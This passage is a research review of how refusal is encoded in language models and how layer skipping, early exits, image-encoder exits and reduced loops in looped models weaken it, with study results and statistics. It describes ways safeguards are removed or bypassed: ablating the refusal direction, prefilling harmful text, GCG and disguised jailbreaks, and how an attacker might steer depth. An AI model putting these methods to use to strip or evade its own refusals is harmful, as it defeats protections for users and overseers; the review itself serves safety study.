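A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) computed a direction in that space for each of 13 chat models by taking the difference between the average state for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the states throughout a model made it answer harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer made the model refuse harmless requests, including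 one for the benefits of yoga.

The best direction came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, layer 25 of 80 in Llama-3 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The direction was easiest to use at these layers, but other layers may contain it too. The researchers excluded the last fifth of each model to avoid directions that merely block particular refusal words, so the method could not have picked a very late layer. Because they removed the direction at every layer, the experiment doesn't show that any one layer is required.

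Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusals and false refusals. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all refusals, along with features specific to each kind.

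### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the fixed text that the chat format adds between the instruction and the answer.

The model's mistakes were compared with two groups of hidden states, one from harmful requests it refused and one from harmless requests it answered. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful group. At the end of the text added after the instruction, they were closer to the harmless group, which the model had also answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the earlier position mostly reflected whether the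 request was harmful, and the later one mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Pushing a state along either one can cause a refusal, so the researchers needed a test that would separate their effects. They asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

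This test has a weakness because saying "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it, as a reader pointed out under the researchers' post about the work. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow and just produce words associated with refusing. It could still determine the first word of an answer, which strongly affects whether the model complies.

Fine-tuning results also support the separation. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. A classifier using that signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) builds on the same finding with a training method that ties the two directions together.

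### How far the studies disagree about location

Earlier studies disagreed, pointing to low, middle or deep layers, often using about 100 prompts or fewer. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) attribute this disagreement to the small samples. They analysed 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts. At the lowest layer, most jailbreaks looked harmless in a sample of 100 prompts per type, but about half resembled the harmful prompts when compared with 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful ones.

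They describe the states of refused harmful prompts as lying inside a "safety boundary", which jailbreaks cross. To estimate its size at a given layer, they moved states in random directions and found the distance at which refusals fell fastest. This distance was smallest in low and middle layers, where jailbreaks also moved the states most.

This may not locate safety specifically. A change made in an early layer passes through every later one, so it has more chances to disrupt the answer. States also tend to grow as layers add to them, so a shift of a fixed size is relatively smaller in deep layers. And the main analysis used Vicuna-7B, which had no additional safety training.

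Comparing methods on the same or closely related models helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. Layer numbers may differ by one between papers.

| Study | What it located | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yao and colleagues | Layers whose scaling changes false refusals | 6–14 | 6–12 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Source of the refusal direction | 14 | 12 |
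| Gao and colleagues | Layers an automatic search chose for a defence | 2 and 12 | Not tested |
| Zong and colleagues | First feed-forward block chosen | Not tested | 8–11 |

All four methods point to roughly layers 8 to 14 of 32, so their results agree more than their conclusions suggest. The main exceptions are in the earliest layers, where Gao and colleagues' search also selected layer 2 and probes can already detect harmful prompts. Differences in method plausibly explain most of this disagreement.

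Models also seem to differ in where refusal sits. The same method took the refusal direction from 26% of the way up Llama-2 70B and 78% of the way up Qwen 72B, so an operator can't apply one model's list of safety layers to another.

Even within one model, the highest-ranked layer may not stand out much. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) finds that the second- and third-ranked layers are also substantially sensitive in every model it covers.

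### Shallow alignment is about tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "shallow alignment" to mean that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. The term does not imply that refusals happen in the first few layers, since a model can run every layer to produce those tokens and still be shallowly aligned.

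They measured this by comparing safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers, one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for next-token probabilities p and q is

Σ p log(p/q)

Suppose a safety-trained model starts with a refusal 95% of the time and its base version 5% of the time. Counting only whether the response starts with a refusal, the divergence is 2.65. If the models give a later token probabilities of 60% and 50%, the same calculation gives 0.02. Qi and colleagues found that in both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

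Those first tokens strongly affect what follows. The Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also started a safety-trained model's answers with harmful text, and it went on to produce harmful content more than half the time once that text was long enough.

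In adaptive models, skipping layers therefore matters most while the model processes the prompt and chooses its first few words. Once the model has begun to comply, running all its layers may be too late to trigger a refusal.

### What should happen when a model skips layers

If a few middle layers store refusal behaviour and no other part of the model can replace those layers, skipping them should remove refusals, while skipping other layers should have no effect on refusals. If several layers store the same behaviour, skipping one should do little, but refusals could disappear suddenly once the model skips enough of those layers. Zong and colleagues found that blocks interact, so skipping a layer could occasionally even increase refusals.

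Each layer adds to the model's state, so the final strength of the refusal direction is roughly the sum of the layers' contributions. This suggests that skipping layers is more likely to prevent a refusal when the sum is only slightly above the level needed to refuse. Suppose a model refuses when the sum reaches 3. It could still refuse a request that scores 6 after skipping several layers, but might comply with one that scores 3.5 after skipping just one. Exiting early could also prevent a refusal even after the direction has formed, because the model may not yet have run the layers that turn it into a refusal word.

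If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, skipping layers could prevent a harmful request from triggering a refusal. The hidden states would still represent the request as harmful, and a monitor could still detect this, but the model would answer anyway. This could happen even if the request went through every layer, because the refusal forms while the model processes the text that the chat format adds after the request. Users don't normally write that text, but what they write affects the hidden states that a router uses to select layers for it.

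Gao and colleagues' account implies that skipping low and middle layers is dangerous and skipping deep ones much less so. FlexiDepth provides a rough test, because it always runs the lower 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which include all the layers listed for that model in the table above. If running those layers were enough, FlexiDepth should refuse about as reliably as the original, but it gave unsafe answers five times as often on WildJailbreak. The adapters that replace its skipped layers may be partly responsible, but they can't explain why Llama-3-8B-Instruct began writing a fake news report when Li and Harris skipped only layer 21. Refusing that prompt, at least, required layer 21, which is well outside the range that any of these studies found for the model.

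## What skipped layers and early exits do to refusals in ordinary models

In October 2026, Li and Harris turned FlexiDepth's skipped layers back on to find out why it gives many more harmful answers than Llama. The same month, Najmuldeen and Mousavi reported that a model's early exits were harder to attack than the full model. Both results can be true because a model gives a harmful answer only if it fails to refuse and can still write something useful.

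### Unsafe answers from layer-skipping models

Li and Harris gave the same prompts to full-depth Llama, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, and used WildGuard to judge the complete answers. The first five rows of the table show unsafe-response rates, and the last two show false-refusal rates.

| Test set | Prompts | Full-depth Llama | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Plain harmful requests | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% |
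| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% |
| WildJailbreak | Disguised harmful requests | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% |
| JailbreakBench Attacks | Harmful requests in jailbreaks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 34.50% |
| HarmBench human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless part | Harmless requests in a similar style | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% |
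| XSTest | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% |

On plain requests, the layer-skipping models were at most about eight points worse than Llama. On disguised requests, FlexiDepth's rate was 33 to 46 points higher than Llama's. A jailbreak may already bring the model close to complying, so this fits the idea that only a strong refusal survives the loss of a few layers. If so, an attacker who steered FlexiDepth onto a less safe path would usually still need to disguise the request.

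Both layer-skipping models accepted more of the elaborate but harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, but refused more of the short harmless questions in XSTest. They seem more willing to go along with elaborate prompts in general. Skipping layers made these models worse at telling which requests to refuse, rather than simply making them refuse less often.

An operator could easily miss the change, because FlexiDepth scored only slightly lower than Llama on two benchmarks: 65.52% compared with 66.95% on MMLU, and 65.66% compared with 70.36% on GSM8K. It may not take much skipping to weaken refusals. On the news text that Luo and colleagues used, FlexiDepth skipped an average of only two to three layers per output token, though Li and Harris's prompts may have led to more skipping.

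The WildJailbreak percentages all fit a sample of 96 prompts: 8 out of 96 is 8.33%, 40 is 41.67% and 30 is 31.25%. This is an inference from the decimals, although Li and Harris do mention a fixed set of 96 requests in their timing tests. With that sample size, the standard error of the gap between FlexiDepth and Llama is

√(0.417 × 0.583 ÷ 96 + 0.083 × 0.917 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.058

A 95% interval for the 33-point gap therefore runs from about 22 to 45 points. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models received the same prompts, which usually makes the true interval narrower. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The results on human-written jailbreaks are stronger evidence, because their percentages are consistent with a set of 1,600 prompts and the gap is even larger.

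### Whether the unsafe answers are usable

All but eight of DiffSkip's 96 WildJailbreak answers fell into repetitive loops, so at least 22 of its 30 unsafe answers did. A looping answer can still be correct. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, DiffSkip looped in 94.92% of answers and still got 63.28% of the problems right, so at least 58% of its answers both looped and contained the correct result. It seems often to answer the question and then fail to stop. Some of its looping answers to harmful requests could therefore be usable, but the judge's verdict doesn't show how many.

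FlexiDepth is the clearer case because it looped in only four of its 96 answers (4.17%), so at least 36 of its 40 unsafe answers were free of loops. FlexiDepth's answers averaged 358 tokens, compared with 123 for Llama, because helping usually takes more words than refusing. As a result, FlexiDepth used about 78% more computation than Llama on these prompts, even though it skipped layers.

An unsafe-response rate can be misleading when a model is badly damaged, as it is by two older compression methods, ShortGPT and LaCo, which permanently cut Llama from 32 layers to 24. WildGuard marked the ShortGPT model's answers as unsafe on 70.44% of HarmBench requests, but the model also refused 76.80% of XSTest's harmless questions, looped in 97.92% of its WildJailbreak answers and solved 2.05% of GSM8K problems. These figures are very little evidence of where refusals come from, since the model had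 lost most of its other abilities too.

Li and Harris got a much more worrying result when they tested Router-Tuning, which makes one skipping decision for a whole sequence, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The version that skips whole layers gave harmful answers to 81.13% of HarmBench requests, up from 4.40% for the original model, and to 69.01% of StrongREJECT requests, up from 1.92%. It rarely looped, and its GSM8K score rose slightly, from 70.74% to 72.02%. So a model can keep its maths ability and lose most of its refusals, even for plain requests. The versions that skip only attention or only feed-forward networks gave harmful answers to fewer HarmBench requests, 34.59% and 42.14% respectively.

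The cause is less clear. Zheng and colleagues describe Router-Tuning as training only the routers, which would suggest that skipping is responsible. But Li and Harris didn't test the converted model with its skipped layers turned back on, so they can't rule out some other effect of the conversion. They also found higher unsafe-response rates in two systems that change how much a model reasons instead of which layers it runs. One of them, Plan-and-Budget, raised the rate on StrongREJECT from 1.6% to 21.3%. Reducing the computation a model uses can weaken its refusals in several ways, so a higher unsafe-response rate in an adaptive model doesn't by itself show that skipped layers are the cause.

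### Running the skipped layers again

Li and Harris separated these explanations for FlexiDepth by making every layer of the trained model run during prefill, during decoding or during both. They meant to keep the prompts and the method of choosing tokens the same.

| Where every layer ran | WildJailbreak, unsafe | HarmBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | XSTest, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
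| Neither phase (normal FlexiDepth) | 41.67% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| Prefill only | 9.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 27.6% |
| Decoding only | 36.4% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 7.2% |

The last row is the most useful for identifying the cause. FlexiDepth's training on Tulu-v2, a general instruction dataset, changed only the routers and adapters. When every layer runs, the adapters are not used, so the model is very close to the original Llama. If the extra training had harmed refusals in some way that didn't involve skipping, this restored model would still have given many unsafe answers. But its rate of unsafe answers was 7.6%, about the same as the original Llama's 8.33%.

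The restored model may still differ slightly from Llama. FlexiDepth multiplies the feed-forward update by the router's score even in layers that run, which may be why the restored model refused more XSTest questions than Llama (7.2% compared with 4.4%).

The experiment also can't separate the effect of removing a layer from the effect of the adapter that replaces it. In principle, the adapters could be pushing the model towards compliance. Li and Harris have some evidence against this from a layer-skipping model of their own, which gave more unsafe answers without its adapters (39.20%) than with them (30.21%). But removing the adapters also cut that model's GSM8K score to 4.02%, so this compares a working model with a broken one.

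The WildJailbreak column also appears to mix samples of different sizes. The restored rates don't correspond to whole numbers of unsafe answers out of 96 prompts, but they do match 24, 91 and 19 out of 250. If the sample was 250, the 41.67% in the first row comes from a different, smaller sample than the rest of the column. This doesn't affect the contrast between prefill and decoding, since those rates appear to share a sample, but it makes the match with Llama less exact. The 95% intervals are roughly 5% to 12% for the restored model and 4% to 16% for Llama. Both are far below FlexiDepth's 32% to 52%, so the conclusion that skipping causes most of the unsafe answers still holds.

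Most of the damage happens during prefill. One likely reason is that the model computes the first word of its answer from its state at the end of prefill. Running every layer during prefill therefore means the model uses its full depth to process the request and to produce the first word, which affects whether it refuses more than any other word.

Running every layer only during prefill raised false refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 27.6%, so some of the improvement in safety may have come from refusing more requests of every kind. When every layer ran in both phases, the model was just as safe and refused far fewer harmless questions. Anyone using a system like AVERT, which also skips layers only while generating the answer, should therefore check for false refusals as well as unsafe answers.

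### One layer at a time

To find out which layers matter, Li and Harris restored each of layers 17 to 32 separately and left the rest of FlexiDepth's path unchanged. With no layers restored, FlexiDepth's unsafe-response rate on these prompts was 50.0%. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 during prefill cut it to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring layer 18 only during decoding also made no difference. Restoring some layers raised the rate, so running more of the model doesn't always make it safer.

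These rates fit a sample of only 32 prompts, in which 50.0% is 16 unsafe answers, 46.9% is 15 and 21.9% is seven. The apparent net effect of restoring a layer is then one answer for layer 23 and nine each for layers 18 and 20. If restoring a layer only flipped borderline answers at random, and exactly nine changed, the probability of all nine becoming safe would be 1 in 512. Li and Harris ran 48 such tests (16 layers in three settings), so the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 9%, and they saw it for two layers. Some layers probably do matter much more than others, but this sample is too small to rank them reliably.

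Layers 18 and 20 are a little above the region that most location studies picked out. This doesn't contradict those studies, because FlexiDepth never skips layers 1 to 16 and so can't show what happens without them.

FlexiDepth leaves the lower half of Llama unchanged, so its states for the prompt after layer 16 should be identical to Llama's, and skipping can't have damaged anything computed up to that point. Li and Harris trained a separate probe on the last prompt token's state at each layer. At layer 16, the probe's AUROC was 0.946, meaning it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. The model's states therefore contained information about the harm, but this didn't always lead to a refusal. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 led to a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had classed them as dangerous.

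Li and Harris then changed one routing decision at a time in the later layers during prefill, and counted a change in the response only when two judges agreed on it. Skipping a single layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, or about 3.4%, while the other 170 refusals survived. Running a layer that the model had skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. A single layer can therefore determine whether the model refuses, but this is rare, as one would expect if several layers contribute to the same refusal.

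This experiment produced the example in which a model began writing a fake news report when layer 21 was skipped. Another of its examples starts with layer 20 already skipped, so Li and Harris were probably using FlexiDepth rather than an unmodified Llama. The adapter at layer 21 may then have contributed to the change, which makes the fake news example weaker evidence that Llama itself needs that layer to refuse.

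In a final test, Li and Harris used a harmless prompt asking for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities, and a harmful one asking for a tutorial on exploiting them. They replaced the harmless prompt's last-token hidden state at layer 16 with the harmful prompt's. The model first declined to provide tutorials, then explained how to repair the vulnerabilities anyway. A random state of the same size didn't produce the refusal. The test used only one pair of prompts, but it supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's tendency to refuse can change separately from how it represents the request.

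### Early exits that were harder to attack

Najmuldeen and Mousavi found that stopping a model early could make an attack less successful. They used Balcony, a method that leaves a pretrained model unchanged and attaches exits to some of its layers. Each exit is one extra transformer block followed by the model's own readout. They placed exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, and trained the exits to match the full model's next-token probabilities on 31.5 billion tokens of synthetic educational text.

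They then attacked each exit separately with GCG, an automated token-level attack from 2023. It ran for 150 steps on each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, a similar test set. These are the attack success rates for the shallowest exit and the full model:

| Model and test set | Exit after layer 15 | Full depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | 4% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 2% | 28% |
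| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 36% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | 46% | 54% |

For Llama 3 on HarmBench, attacks succeeded 12% of the time at the exits after layers 18 and 21, between the 4% and 28% at the other exits. Each test used 50 requests, so 4% and 28% are 2 and 14 successes, and a 95% interval for the difference is about 10 to 38 points. The Llama 2 difference on HarmBench is four requests, with an interval from −11 to 27 points, so it could easily be chance. The evidence that shallow exits resist attacks better therefore comes mostly from Llama 3.

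That model's shallowest exit was also much less capable. At layer 15, Llama 3 scored 31.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 62.1% at full depth. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, it scored 51.9% compared with 79.2%. Llama 2's exit at the same layer kept much more of the model's ability, scoring 63.0% on HellaSwag compared with 76.0% at full depth, and was almost as easy to attack as the full model. A weak exit may be unable to write an answer that a judge would count as harmful.

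Najmuldeen and Mousavi disagree in part. Adding the attack text to ordinary test questions barely changed the scores at most exits, so they conclude that weakness doesn't explain the resistance. But this shows only that the attack text doesn't make an exit much worse, and the exit may have been weak to begin with. Elsewhere in the paper, they link Llama 3's resistance to how little ability to follow instructions has formed at that depth, which seems the better explanation.

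The exit after layer 18 scored 61.4% on MMLU, nearly as high as the full model, and still resisted most attacks. It isn't a clear counterexample, though, because a multiple-choice answer takes only one correct token, so a good MMLU score doesn't show that an exit can write several coherent paragraphs. In Luo and colleagues' tests, LayerSkip without its last eight layers scored 0.650 on MMLU, compared with 0.673 for the full model, but solved none of the GSM8K problems.

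It helps to split the unsafe-response rate into two parts:

unsafe-response rate = share of requests not refused × share of those answers that are harmful

Najmuldeen and Mousavi's results don't tell us whether shallow exits refuse more or less often than the full model, because incoherent answers can lower the rate of harmful answers just as refusals do. Suppose, using made-up refusal rates, that the full model refuses 72% of attacked requests and answers the rest harmfully. Its harmful-answer rate is 28%. If an early exit refuses only 40%, but just one in 15 of its remaining answers is coherent enough to count as harmful, its rate is 4%. To find out which refuses more often, Najmuldeen and Mousavi would need to count refusals and incoherent answers separately, and to test each exit on unaltered requests as well.

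It isn't clear that their models had learned to refuse. The paper calls the underlying models safety-aligned but also describes them as pretrained LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which are usually the names of the versions without chat training. The HellaSwag scores also suggest that these were base models. The full Llama 3 model scored 79.2%, while Li and Harris measured 69.3% for the Instruct version and Luo and colleagues measured 70.6%. Differences in test set-up could explain some of that gap. If these were base models, the study measured how easily an attack gets each exit to produce harmful text, and there were few trained refusals for an early exit to remove.

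The attack also limits the conclusions. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used one method with a fixed number of steps, and the attack did about three times worse, by its own measure of progress, at Llama 3's layer-15 exit than at full depth. A longer or different search might do better there. They also fixed the exit in advance, so no prompt could change how many layers ran.

FlexiDepth and Balcony give different results partly because FlexiDepth starts from a chat model that refuses well and keeps most of that model's ability. According to Luo and colleagues, FlexiDepth also uses the first and last layers more often than the middle ones, so its states usually pass through the layers that turn them into fluent text. An early exit cuts off those last layers and uses a small replacement instead. An attacker would probably gain more from a path that skips a few layers in the upper half of a model than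 from one that stops halfway.

### Stopping early in an image encoder

A refusal can also fail when every layer of the language model runs. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) showed this with models that accept both pictures and text. In LLaVA-1.5, a 24-layer image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, a small network converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them with the text. LLaVA-1.5 normally takes these vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Bachu and colleagues took them from other layers instead and called the resulting weakness ICET, short for "image encoder early exit".

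They paired harmful text with harmless pictures, such as a city skyline or a television. In their examples, LLaVA-1.5 refused with the usual vectors and complied when the vectors came from an earlier layer. They saw the same behaviour in LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. For LLaVA-1.5, they averaged the unsafe-response rate over groups of exits. Llama Guard judged the answers, and three volunteers judged a smaller set without knowing which exit had produced each answer. The table shows results for the researchers' own set of 100 text and picture pairs, and accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

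| Encoder exit | Unsafe, Llama Guard | Unsafe, human raters | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–8 | 75.38% | 29.54% | 24.80% |
| Layers 9–16 | 70.00% | 55.10% | 47.25% |
| Layers 17–24 | 48.50% | 66.00% | 74.14% |

Llama Guard rated the earliest exits as the most dangerous, but human volunteers found the opposite, perhaps because Llama Guard counts empty agreement as harmful. In one example, it marked a one-sentence answer as unsafe although the model had only said it could do what the user asked and gave no instructions. *Layer-wise Alignment* also notes that early exits sometimes produce incomplete or incoherent answers. The volunteers agreed closely with one another, but each rated only 200 answers across all the settings, so every human figure rests on a few dozen answers at most. In a second set, which paired AdvBench requests with everyday photographs, the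 volunteers found the middle exits the most harmful, at 83.33%.

The tables don't give a separate rate for the encoder's usual layer, so they can't show how much early exits increase the danger. LLaVA-1.5 may not have refused very reliably to begin with, because its language model, Vicuna-7B, had no additional safety training. Individual examples that change from refusal to compliance are better evidence of an effect than the averages.

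Bachu and colleagues attribute the effect to a mismatch with training. The language model learned to answer and to refuse using vectors from one encoder layer. Vectors from other layers are unfamiliar input, and refusals don't reliably carry over to them. Training the model on vectors from an early exit made its answers at that exit safer, which gives the explanation some support.

The same thing could be happening in FlexiDepth. When a token skips layer 18, layer 19 receives a state unlike those it received during Llama's training, and the adapter only partly corrects this. Restoring layer 18 may therefore help because the later layers get familiar input again, not because layer 18 contains anything specific to refusals. Li and Harris's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. If the mismatch is the main cause, protecting a fixed list of "safety layers" wouldn't be enough,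 because skipping other layers could still disrupt the ones on the list.

Bachu and colleagues say they don't regard ICET as a new jailbreak, and a user normally can't choose which encoder layer a model reads from. But if an operator added an exit rule that depended on the picture, an attacker could try to influence the exit through the picture without changing the harmful text. That would avoid one of the main difficulties of depth steering in text-only models. Bachu and colleagues chose the exits themselves, so their results don't show whether a picture could influence the exit.

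## What fewer loops do to refusals in looped models

When FlexiDepth skips a layer, that layer's weights never process the token. A looped model run for fewer loops still uses all its weights. Ouro-1.4B applies all 24 of its layers in every loop, so if its refusals weaken at one loop, missing "safety layers" can't be the reason. All the main experiments on looped models used a fixed number of loops, so the prompt had no influence on depth.

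### Ouro's first safety results

Ouro's developers, Zhu and colleagues, reported in October 2025 that harmful answers became rarer as they added loops. They ran the models for one to eight loops on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4o scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate was the share of answers that scored 5. With four loops, the Thinking versions, which had extra reasoning training, had harmful rates of 0.009 (three answers) at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.003 (one answer) at 2.6 billion. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model, also had a rate of 0.009.

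Safety kept improving at five to eight loops, although the developers had trained the released models with four for most of pretraining. The extra loops did not improve general ability, and the 1.4-billion-parameter base model's MMLU score fell from 67.45% at four loops to 64.49% at eight.

The harmful rate includes only answers with the worst score, so an answer that scored 4 counts as safe. Zhu and colleagues also limited the base models' answers to 128 tokens, which is often too short for detailed instructions, but allowed the Thinking models 8,192.

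It isn't clear where Ouro's refusals come from. The Thinking models were fine-tuned on 8.3 million examples of maths, code, science and conversation, and the listed sources include no dedicated safety dataset. The models may have learned to refuse from general conversations, and refusals learned that way could be easier to lose than those from deliberate safety training.

### Running half the loops

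A year later, Azizi and colleagues measured refusals, harmful answers and maths ability at each number of loops. Their 260 harmful prompts came from AdvBench, XSTest and JailbreakBench, another standard test set. Their 200 harmless prompts included 100 JailbreakBench requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, so a model couldn't tell the two kinds apart by subject alone. They used a judge model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, to label the answers and ran a simple check for common refusal openings.

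Shallow models often write broken text, so the researchers applied the repetition filter described earlier before scoring. At full depth it kept at least 92% of the Ouro models' answers. They then measured the effect of depth in four ways:

- *Plain generation* lets the model write up to 512 tokens.
- *Forced answer* cuts the model's reasoning short and scores only the answer that follows, because some models otherwise use up their token limit before answering.
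- *Equal length* cuts each prompt's answers to the shortest one the model gave at any depth.
- *Scoring without generating* compares the probability of a sentence that starts to comply with that of a fixed refusal. It needs no judge.

The table shows results from plain generation.

| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Unsafe-response rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
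| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 |

Cutting Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four loops to two lowered the number of maths problems it solved from 93 to 83 out of 120, but raised the number of harmful answers it gave from 10 to 53. The increase in harmful answers is much too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 22 percentage points. Broken text doesn't explain the increase either, because 99% of the model's answers at two loops passed the filter for it.

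At two loops, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's unsafe-response rate rose only from 0.035 to 0.054, or from 9 answers to 14. At one loop the rate was 0.344. Its answers were still coherent 96% of the time, but it lost about a third of its maths accuracy. An operator who halved the loop count would therefore make the smaller model much less safe but barely affect the larger one's safety, at least on plain requests.

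The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When Ouro-2.6B-Thinking ran one loop, a larger version of Qwen3Guard gave it an unsafe-response rate of 0.204 rather than 0.344. The larger version still rated far more answers as harmful at one loop than at four in all three models.

At two or more loops, the refusal gaps from the three methods that generate text differed by at most 0.035. The method without generated text gave mixed results across models. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking assigned the compliant sentence a higher probability than the refusal on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop. For harmless prompts, the figure rose only from 76.0% to 78.0%. Ouro-1.4B also moved towards compliance on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect, so the evidence for this larger model comes only from generated answers.

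### Whether refusals fade before ability does

Azizi and colleagues argue that refusal fades faster than any other ability they measured. To compare refusal with maths, they divided each model's score at one loop by its score at full depth. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its GSM8K accuracy, a difference with a 95% interval of 5 to 43 percentage points. The other two models also kept a smaller share of their refusal gap than of their accuracy, but their intervals include zero.

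GSM8K is also a fairly easy test for these models. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scored 46.30% at four loops and 25.00% at two. It kept 54% of its accuracy there, compared with 78% of its refusal gap in Azizi and colleagues' test. On OlympiadBench, which has olympiad-level science and maths problems, it fell from 71.55% to 2.22% at one loop. So cutting loops weakens refusals sooner than it weakens easy maths ability, but later than it weakens hard maths ability. An attacker who wanted help with a difficult technical task might gain little from a model running fewer loops, even if it had stopped refusing, though fake reviews or scam messages need much less reasoning.

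### Harm that the model detects but doesn't refuse

Information about whether a prompt is harmful is available after just one loop. Azizi and colleagues trained a probe for each loop on the last prompt token's state, using 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probes' AUC (the measure Li and Harris used for their probes) was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four.

Zhu and colleagues had suggested instead that shallow models have trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They used principal component analysis to plot the states for 200 questions beginning with "How to", half of them harmful. The two groups moved apart with more loops, and most unsafe answers came from prompts near the boundary between them. The two results don't contradict each other, because a probe can use a small difference that such a plot leaves out, as with the cosine comparisons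 in ordinary models.

Azizi and colleagues think the shallow model has not yet formed the direction that turns this information into a refusal. To find the direction at each depth, they subtracted the average state for prompts the model answered from the average state for prompts it refused. The table shows each direction's cosine similarity to the one at full depth.

| Model | After one loop | After two loops | After three loops |
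|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.412 | 0.801 | 0.982 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.486 | 0.910 | 0.989 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.842 | 0.965 | 0.996 |

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose direction formed earliest, also kept the most refusal behaviour at one loop. The other two models don't fit this pattern, since Ouro-1.4B had the least settled direction after one loop but kept more of its refusal gap than Ouro-1.4B-Thinking did.

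To test whether the direction causes refusals, the researchers removed it at full depth. Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 0.950 to 0.130, which is strong evidence that the direction causes refusals in that model. The rate fell only from 0.980 to 0.750 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, and from 0.950 to 0.890 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Most refusals in the two Thinking models must therefore depend on something else, perhaps further directions like those later work has found in ordinary models.

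In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, adding the full-depth direction to the state after one loop raised the refusal rate from 0.320 to 0.910 on harmful prompts and from 0.490 to 0.690 on harmless ones. The refusal gap (harmful minus harmless) rose from −0.170 to 0.220. Adding a random direction of the same length also raised the gap, to −0.050, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing the state in any direction. In the other two models, the full-depth direction increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts about equally, so it did not make the models better at choosing what to refuse.

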